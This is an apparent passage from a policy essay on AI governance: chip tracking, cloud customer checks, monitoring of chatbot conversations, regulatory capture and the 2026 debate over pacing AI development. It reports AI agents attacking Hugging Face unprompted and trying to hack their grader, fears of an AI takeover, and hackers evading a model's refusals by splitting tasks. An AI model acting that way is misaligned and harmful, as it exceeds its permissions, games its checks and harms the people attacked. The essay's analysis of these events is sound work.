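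The mechanisms listed in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include inspections of the data centre, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and "pings". To ping a chip, a trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. The owner therefore can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be near a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away.

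The server gets the chip's approximate location but no information about what it is computing. However, a smuggler who extracted the secret key could answer from another machine, and a chip that stays in Singapore can still serve a customer in China over the internet. The other mechanisms also have gaps. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger without legal training, points out that the Act's March 2026 version requires only "periodic" inspections. Owners who know the date of an inspection can move or replace chips beforehand.

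Location checks directly address smuggling. They do nothing to stop an American company from losing control of its own model, and they help with catastrophic misuse only if the dangerous developer is in a restricted country. Location records could help the United States stay ahead of China, or help several countries verify an agreement to slow down. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund makes the first argument, telling legislators that location checks will keep American AI "dominant globally", even though the fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence warning about extinction. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* likewise supports the bill as a way to protect "America's AI dominance". The fund may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade Congress, but that argument makes the measure's connection to extinction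 harder to see.

Nvidia has publicly opposed "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the passage it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation. A company could still install one, and a later Congress could require one.

The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company already offers customers a monitoring tool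 that could indicate which country their chips are in.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that this gave the bill new urgency. The case created a policy window for a bill that was already ten months old, though the bill was well suited to the alleged crime.

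Supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, as supporters of Section 702 have done. By July they expected it to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. As of 4 December Congress had not passed the package. If it does, the March text would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement.

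### Who rents the computers

A developer who can't buy enough chips can rent them from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Governments have considered making these companies identify their customers, as banks must. In the United States the idea is older than the concern about AI. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft identity checks for foreigners who rent American servers, because hackers were using the servers anonymously. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

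The Commerce Department combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2024 that would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough power to train a very large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

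The two halves of the federal proposal addressed different dangers. A name and a payment record help investigators find a hacker, but they reveal very little about whether a model is dangerous. The report on large training runs was more relevant to the AI risk, though it would have covered only foreigners.

Cloud providers also need to know who is behind a customer to comply with the November 2026 rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies. But that check concerns nationality, so a reckless developer from an approved country would pass it. Records of large training runs could also have commercial value, because the biggest cloud companies develop their own AI and rent computers to competitors.

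### What people ask the model

AI companies collect revealing information from users. A company that hosts a model receives every question in readable form, so it can run classifiers over the conversations and have employees read the ones that are flagged. Companies look for dangers including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. Under its 2025 privacy policy, Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

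Companies also check users' identities. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some business customers for government identification before giving them its most advanced models, and in February 2026 it offered verified users wider access for cybersecurity work. These checks let a company answer a vaccine researcher's question that it would refuse to answer for an unverified user. They can also help a company keep out competitors who want to copy its models.

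Most monitoring of AI conversations began as company policy. As of early 2026, no US federal law required AI companies to search conversations for misuse, although they had to report child abuse material they found. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that its reviewers could tell the police about imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, a person whose account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had not told the police about the account because it saw no credible, imminent plan. After Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, the company loosened its criteria for reporting.

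People who think mass-casualty misuse is near have a good case for monitoring users. In April 2025 researchers published a test of practical virology problems on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities. Growing a virus takes much more than correct answers, but expert advice is one of the things a would-be attacker lacks. If a company sells access to such advice, reading suspicious requests seems a modest precaution, and it is far less intrusive than filming people in their homes.

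An attacker can evade a model's refusals by dividing a dangerous project into parts that look harmless. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. They posed as security testers and gave the model small tasks whose purpose was hard to see. Anthropic discovered the campaign by examining patterns of activity and then banned the accounts, though the hackers had already broken into a few of the targets. A company that deleted every conversation immediately could hardly have connected the tasks.

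Monitoring hosted models does not cover open-weight models, which people can download and run where no company sees their questions. As open-weight models improve, monitoring hosted ones addresses less of the danger. Someone who sincerely supports that monitoring for safety then has a reason to support restricting downloads or watching chips and cloud customers more closely.

### Documented and feared uses

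The clearest documented secondary uses of monitoring data involve conversations with AI systems. OpenAI normally keeps business customers' data for up to 30 days to look for abuse. In May 2025 the judge handling *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve this data, along with chats that users had deleted. The order applied until September, and the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported that investigators had used a warrant to get information from OpenAI about a person suspected of running child abuse websites.

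A court authorised both uses, and the second was clearly worthwhile, but neither had anything to do with catastrophic misuse. Any company that stores messages can receive such orders, so safety monitoring didn't cause them. But a company that keeps conversations longer for safety has more to hand over.

The other two kinds of monitoring have no comparable record, because Congress has not yet required location checks and the 2024 cloud rule never took effect. In August 2025 *Reuters* reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers, but they did so to catch smugglers, which is the stated purpose. A month earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its chips, citing American proposals to track them. Nvidia denied that there were any. Fears that officials will shut down chips remotely or use cloud records against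 political opponents are still predictions, though what happened to earlier surveillance powers supports them. These fears are more serious for monitoring of conversations, which can reveal a person's illnesses and opinions, than for a location ping that reveals a rough distance.

### Checks that reveal less

Monitoring can answer a narrow question without exposing everything behind it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, 20,000 chips running for 30 days can perform at most

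20,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The company could report only that a customer might have used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, without looking at the data or the model. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model passes the same threshold, though they must also provide documents about the model.

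Such a report doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, and a cloud company's estimate doesn't even show whether the customer was training a model or running a weather simulation. A customer could also stay below the limit by dividing the work among several providers. To catch that, somebody would have to add up each customer's use across providers, which would bring back the central record of names that the design was supposed to avoid. As developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations, officials will have reason to lower the limit, and the reports will cover more ordinary customers.

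The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the training on a secure computer to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could then confirm that the developer had followed the rules without taking a copy of the model. But they would have to trust the chips and know where enough of them were, so the scheme also depends on tracking hardware.

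Privacy is harder to protect when the danger is one person. Anthropic's Clio system, published in 2024, summarises conversations, removes personal details and groups similar conversations, so employees can see what people use the model for without reading their chats. To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups that contain too few people, which means it could easily discard the conversations of the only user planning to make a virus. A company that wants to stop that user has to be able to identify them.

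Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard, in which several independent parties must agree before anyone sees the sensitive information. An AI company might hold a flagged conversation while a separate body held the user's name, and a judge would have to approve putting the two together. This would prevent a curious employee or a single overreaching agency from identifying the user, but not a government that controlled the company, the separate body and the judge. It would also cause some delay in an emergency.

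## How AI safety rules can favour the largest companies

Location checks, identity checks and records of training runs all cost money, and large companies can pay for them more easily than small ones. Almost every safety rule favours large companies to some degree, whatever its purpose. This is regulatory capture only if the public ends up worse off and the companies helped to bring that about, so showing that Google can follow a rule more easily than a startup is not enough to prove capture.

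### What a $5 million rule costs

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, hire an auditor and file reports, which costs $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. A company with annual revenue of $10 million would spend half of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent. The smaller company would probably close or sell itself to a larger one.

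The large company could even profit from the law. For example, it might compete with ten small companies that each have $10 million in annual revenue, and the law might drive five of them out of the market. If half of their combined $50 million in revenue moves to the large company, and it keeps 30% of that as profit, it gains $7.5 million. After paying $5 million for compliance, it is $2.5 million better off. It would then have a reason to support the law even if the law made nobody safer, as Stigler's theory predicts.

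An exemption for small companies changes the result. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The same line would have this effect on the $5 million rule:

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent, no exemption | Share of revenue spent, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
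| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The ten small companies stay in business, and the large one pays its $5 million without gaining their customers. Companies just above the threshold now pay the largest share of their revenue, but that share is only about 1 per cent. Real costs also depend partly on how many models a company has to test, so the example somewhat exaggerates the advantage of size.

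Exempting companies with low revenue can weaken safety, because a company with almost no revenue can raise a billion dollars from investors and train a model as capable as anyone's. A threshold based on computing power would cover that company and still exempt the thousands of startups that only adapt existing models, though officials would have to keep updating it. California's SB 53 uses both kinds of threshold. In a 2026 post archived by The Code, Dario Amodei of Anthropic says that such laws "completely exempt" companies below the revenue threshold. This slightly overstates the exemption in SB 53, because a small company that trains a very large model must still publish some information about it and report serious incidents.

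A threshold that exempts startups can also exempt large companies that ought to be covered, if it is set too high. Some experts interviewed for a 2024 study of regulatory capture by Wei and colleagues said that industry had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising the compute threshold so that fewer advanced models would be covered.

### Licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. If a model helps someone release a deadly virus, a fine afterwards is no use, so officials need to be able to stop the company beforehand. Governments license nuclear plants for a similar reason.

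A licensing requirement is a strong barrier to entry because a company can't operate without a licence. Waiting for the licence may cost more than the paperwork. A startup that spends $2 million a month and waits a year spends $24 million before it can sell anything, while an established company keeps selling its existing models.

Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers. A capability threshold would exempt most of them, but not a well-funded newcomer about to catch up with OpenAI, the competitor OpenAI had most reason to fear. But in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release models would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. If he had wanted licences to keep out rivals, it is odd that he turned against them just as his rivals were multiplying. He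 may have believed in them and changed his mind, or he may have known in 2023 that Congress was unlikely to act.

### Limits on open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users with some skill can remove its safeguards. Leicht's essay on government control of AI, *Locked Down*, describes how Anthropic persuaded the Trump administration to accept the release of its Fable 5 model by demonstrating the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The developer of an open-weight model can't offer that assurance, because users control the software. That would be a strong reason not to publish a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

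Open-weight models also limit what other companies can charge. A hospital that can run a good model for the cost of electricity and computers won't pay much for a slightly better one. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* lists restrictions on open-source models first among the measures it says would benefit Anthropic. It compares these restrictions to approval rules so costly that no maker of generic drugs could enter the market. The comparison describes the incentive well, but regulators can't recall a downloaded model the way they can recall a bad drug.

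An exemption for small companies helps little, since the danger depends on what the model can do, not on who made it. A rule could instead allow any model that passes a test, for example of how much it helps with biological weapons. Leicht suggests research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones in a way that users can't easily reverse. If that works, much of the safety case for broader limits will disappear, and it will be easier to see who still supports them.

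Because the best open-weight models currently come from China, Leicht observes, officials who want to restrict them can call them dangerous, bad for the American market and the product of theft. The argument about danger would apply equally to an American model with the same abilities. Companies that defend open models also have a commercial interest in them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs the models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that build on them.

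### Restricted release

A developer can also restrict its strongest model to selected users. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Such a model is useful to both attackers and defenders, and defenders need time to make repairs, so it makes sense to start with organisations whose software millions of people use.

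Anthropic's decision to limit access gives the chosen organisations a powerful tool before their competitors get it, and a small security firm is less likely to be among them. The decision is a poor example of a developer using safety to enrich itself, because Anthropic gave up sales and the companies most likely to gain are its favoured customers.

According to Leicht, the government then stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing, told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, and imposed export controls on Fable 5 that for a time took it off the market altogether. No statute set out how officials should make these decisions. Leicht thinks the security case for control is good, but he fears that power will concentrate in the intelligence agencies, where neither Congress nor outside experts can follow what happens. Unwritten rules probably also favour large companies, because their staff know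 which officials to contact.

### The call for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026 people inside the industry began to ask for the means to slow AI development, which would affect competition far more than testing or audits. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone could control. Stan (2026) counted the first signatures in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the total later reached 1,171. The statement asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees argued that no company or country could slow down alone. Because they asked only for the means to slow down and not for a slowdown itself,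 the statement offered their employers little to profit from.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down AI: it had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic would do at once. He also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Agreeing on limits was legally difficult, so he wanted the government to grant an antitrust waiver.

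Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds regardless of the justification. These can include agreements between competitors to limit output. An analysis in Lawfare warns that a detailed pact among AI companies about when to release new products could look like an agreement to limit output, however good its purpose.

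The law has reason to be suspicious when competitors agree not to build better AI models. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on a better model, mainly because each fears losing customers to the other. When both models are finished, the companies divide the market as before. If they had agreed not to build them, each would have saved $10 billion, and their customers would have gone without a better product. The agreement would also have given safety researchers more time, so no one could tell from the profit whether the companies wanted money or safety.

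Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant to reassure people who worried about those losses, but he also described what an established company would want from a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the suggestion comes from the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

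Whether a slowdown protects the leading company depends on which companies it applies to. A company that is six months ahead would see its lead shrink to four months if it alone had to wait two months before using its newest model, but would keep its full lead if every company had to wait. In the archived post, Amodei says that Anthropic prefers a slowdown that restrains only the very best models and lets others catch up, which would hurt the leading companies' business. A private agreement among the leading companies might not take that form, and customers would have no say in it.

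### Sacks's reply and the subscribers' lawsuit

David Sacks answered Amodei the same night. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been President Trump's adviser on AI until March and now chaired the president's council on science and technology. *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and agree not to build superintelligence, which they could simply do because they were the frontier. But he said they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an official approval process. He argued that product liability, under which injured people can sue a manufacturer, would discipline them well enough.

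Sacks had a point about the waiver, because a broadly worded one could let companies use safety meetings to agree on release dates or prices. Limiting it to published safety standards and having officials attend the meetings would remove most of that danger. His faith in liability is harder to defend. Liability works when a faulty product injures a few people, but no company can pay more than it owns, and a lawsuit is useless after a catastrophe that kills millions. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a similar position on television the next day, saying that companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

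On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly backed Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case from such public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. They also cited the employees' statement from July.

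The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. They object to rivals making an agreement without the government, which is more or less what Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to do. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies governed its safety. He may be right that such agreements are unreliable, but the risk of human extinction has very little to do with the value of a chatbot subscription.

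The White House chose a third course, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The largest companies had avoided both binding rules and a slowdown. A week later Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but thought companies could still discuss safety with each other if the talks were properly structured.

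### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Until then critics had mostly accused the company of wanting rules that were too strict. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates objected to the draft because they considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

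Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, though the standard must not be so high that the power could never be used. He compared the procedure to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz, a writer who wants much stricter rules, replied that the harm from an uncontrolled AI system may not be limited as it is in a workplace accident, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. The government might also have to rely on evidence from an evaluator the company had picked. He thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

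Cimino's worry about abuse was reasonable, given what had happened to Fable 5. But an official who must prove imminent danger needs good information, and a company that chooses its own examiner has some control over how much of that information exists.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. If twenty states each had a rule that cost a developer $5 million a year, the developer would spend $100 million a year, while a single federal rule would cost $5 million. That saving would matter most to a small company, so replacing state laws does not necessarily favour the largest. A federal rule weaker than the state rules it replaced would favour the whole industry. Cimino said that Anthropic would accept overriding state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the company would rewrite the passage to leave more to the states. Mowshowitz answered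 that the draft's standard had not been strong.

The draft copied from California's law the level of danger at which its duties applied. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider that level. He added that the draft was a starting point for a divided Congress and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Even so, a draft bill is better evidence of what a company will accept than an essay by its chief executive.

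### The November proposals

Amodei answered some of these complaints on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a general pause as impractical and undesirable. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of this wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

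The speed limit fits the danger Amodei described, because it acts on the process he fears. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the limit in a model of AI progress made by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. In September Amodei had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The figures depend on the accuracy of the forecasting model, but they give legislators an estimate of what the measure would achieve, which is rare in this debate.

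Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors who expected it to cost the company heavily would have sold. But the shares had been volatile since the company went public eleven days earlier, so one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a slowdown would cost.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks called it regulatory capture. That charge is weakest against the speed limit, which would delay the companies with the strongest models and let a challenger catch up. It is more plausible against the assessments and audits, which have fixed costs, but whether it holds there depends on where Congress sets the threshold.

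### What two studies found

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only a minority stressed the classic worry that large companies would use strict rules to shut out small ones. Most also thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured, though they were uneasy about how much influence companies had. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence what officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13.

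Seventeen interviews can't show how common capture is, and people who work for think tanks and advocacy groups may notice missing rules more readily than excessive ones. The study also predates 2026. It is useful mainly because it distinguishes two opposite outcomes that people call "capture".

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies influence or evade regulation, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and disregarding existing law. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, somebody also made an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 per cent, followed by appeals to the national interest, including the race with other countries,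 and then competitiveness, at 12 per cent.

The researchers found eleven recurring arguments, and fear of an AI catastrophe was not one of them. This is considerable evidence against the claim that such fear is the main means of capture in AI policy. The argument could easily have appeared, because three quarters of the articles came from Reuters coverage of three periods, the first of which included the 2023 summit in Britain where governments discussed catastrophic risks from AI. In these articles, people who wanted to serve the industry usually argued for fewer rules.

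The finding has limits. The researchers chose the other 25 articles from a collection they had made while studying capture, and their definition is broad enough to include breaches of copyright and privacy law. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100. The researchers were looking mostly for ways of weakening or escaping regulation, so they may have missed strict rules that benefited large companies. The most recent articles date from March 2025. Counting arguments also doesn't measure their success, since a single well-timed warning could change the law more than many complaints about red tape.

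The third most common argument, the national interest, partly overlaps with the fear of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner and others have used the danger of superintelligence as a reason for America to build it first, and a newspaper would probably report that as an appeal to the national interest. Some appeals to the national interest may therefore rest on fear of catastrophe.

### Who makes the accusation of capture

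The accusation has become a political tool. In October 2025 Sacks said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In June 2026 Amodei called, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. They did, and by August, Fortune (2026) reports, Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

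Many of the accusers would gain from having no rules. Venture capitalists' startups can release products sooner if nobody has to approve them. Wei and colleagues cite accusations by Andreessen Horowitz, Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist) and the head of Hugging Face as examples that seem to serve the accuser's interests. Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time, and Hugging Face distributes them. These interests don't make the accusation false, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't make its warnings false.

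Other accusers want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no rules are needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them. Hanley and Rao, like Karpf, object to companies managing the danger among themselves. These critics have little to gain commercially, though antitrust advocates were trying to restrain large technology companies long before the companies talked about slowing down. A reader can tell the two groups apart by what each would put in place of the rule it attacks.

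Amodei replied to Sacks and others in August that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. The exemptions in California's laws support his claim, but limits on open-weight models would not, because they would remove a cheap alternative to Anthropic's own products.

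The campaign against AI regulation is well funded. Birhane and colleagues mention a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, whose backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. The committee, Leading the Future, later said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Birhane and colleagues also count Mark Zuckerberg among its founders, but Meta set up its own committees. Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework for AI, and it has opposed politicians who sponsored state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised.

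### Testing both sides against the lobbying record

Lobbying records can help to check these claims. A company that wanted a rule to shut out small rivals, rather than for safety, would push for high fixed costs and resist exemptions. Anthropic did the opposite in California. Amodei says the company objected to SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, because its threshold was too low. Anthropic then supported SB 53, which had a higher threshold.

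A month after Sam Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did Google and Meta. OpenAI seems much more likely to have wanted few binding rules than strict ones that would shield it from competitors. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared that companies would get few binding rules.

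Opponents of regulation often say they are protecting startups. If that is their aim, they should have little objection to a law that exempts startups. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 even though it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm reasonably argued that many startups build on large open-weight models and would suffer if Meta stopped releasing them. That argument doesn't apply to SB 53, which doesn't stop anyone from releasing models, but the firm's head of government affairs still warned that the law could squeeze out startups.

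Official disclosures are of limited use for such tests. American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. In 2024 Meta reported about $24 million, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. Meta's figure covers everything from privacy to taxes, so it doesn't show how much the company spent opposing AI rules. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, with industry employing 85 per cent of them. The count doesn't show what those lobbyists asked for. Letters to legislators and proposed amendments are more informative, and a leaked draft is better still.

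Even a consistent record doesn't prove a motive. Supporting an exemption for companies below $500 million puts Anthropic at very little disadvantage, because OpenAI and Google are far above the line and have to follow the same rules. The speed limit would be a harder test of Anthropic's motives, since it would restrict whichever company had the strongest model. Anthropic's October draft did not include one. Cimino said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could be put into legal language. If its next draft requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, Anthropic will have asked Congress for a rule that could reduce its own lead.

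## How researchers can describe a risk so that it is harder to misuse

Researchers who warn of a danger can decide how to word the warning and which measures to recommend with it, though they can't control what companies ask of Congress or what ministers put into a bill. The record of earlier measures gives some idea of what would help.

| Episode | Danger cited | Measure | Use beyond that danger | What limited it |
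|---|---|---|---|---|
| American access to encrypted data, 1993–2016 | Drug dealers, terrorists, kidnappers | A built-in way to open calls and phones | None, because the proposals failed | Technical objections and companies' opposition |
| European scanning of messages, since 2021 | Child sexual abuse | Software that searches private messages | None on record, though Europol wanted to look for other material | Parliament, which excluded encrypted messages |
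| Section 213, since 2001 | Terrorism | Secret searches | Mostly drug cases | Warrants and a 30-day cap on the first delay |
| Section 702, since 2008 | Terrorism and other foreign threats | Collection of foreigners' messages | Searches for Americans, including political donors | Expiry dates and pressure from overseers |
| British councils, since 2000 | Crime and disorder | Covert surveillance | School places, dog fouling | From 2012, a magistrate and a minimum offence |
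| Title 42, 2020–2023 | Covid | Expulsion without an asylum hearing | Control of migration | Courts, slowly, and the end of the health emergency |
| Australian salmon ban, from 1975 | Fish diseases | Import ban | Probably protection of local producers | A WTO ruling, after Canada complained |

Limits held best when an outsider could tell whether officials had crossed them. Anyone can look up whether an offence carries six months in prison, but whether surveillance is "proportionate" is a matter of opinion. Officials in Poole persuaded themselves that it was proportionate to follow a family to check a school application.

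A limit also worked only if someone had the means and a reason to enforce it. Canada had a reason because it wanted to sell salmon, and Apple had one because it wanted to sell secure phones. Migrants whom agents expelled within hours lacked the means, because they had little chance to find a lawyer. Expiry dates worked only when someone other than whoever was using the power had to renew it. Congress has to vote to renew Section 702, but the CDC could extend its own 30-day border order, and kept it in force for two years before deciding to end it.

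These seven cases are well known, most of them because something went wrong, so they can't show how often limits hold in general. A researcher's choice of words was not enough on its own to stop any of these measures. The cryptographers came closest, and they had the support of some of the world's richest companies. Careful wording can make misuse easier to notice and argue against, but it can't prevent misuse.

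### Naming the pathway and the remedy

A warning is harder to misuse if it describes the chain of events that would lead to the harm. Readers can then ask which step a proposed measure would prevent. The CDC's border order described infection spreading in crowded stations, so critics could point out that keeping children in hotels for weeks didn't fit that explanation. The order survived anyway, so this kind of detail helps critics more than it restrains officials.

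Describing how a catastrophe could happen also has drawbacks. Researchers may not know how a new technology will go wrong, and a vivid account of one kind of accident can lead legislators to neglect other kinds. Someone who warns about engineered viruses has to leave out whatever would help a reader make one.

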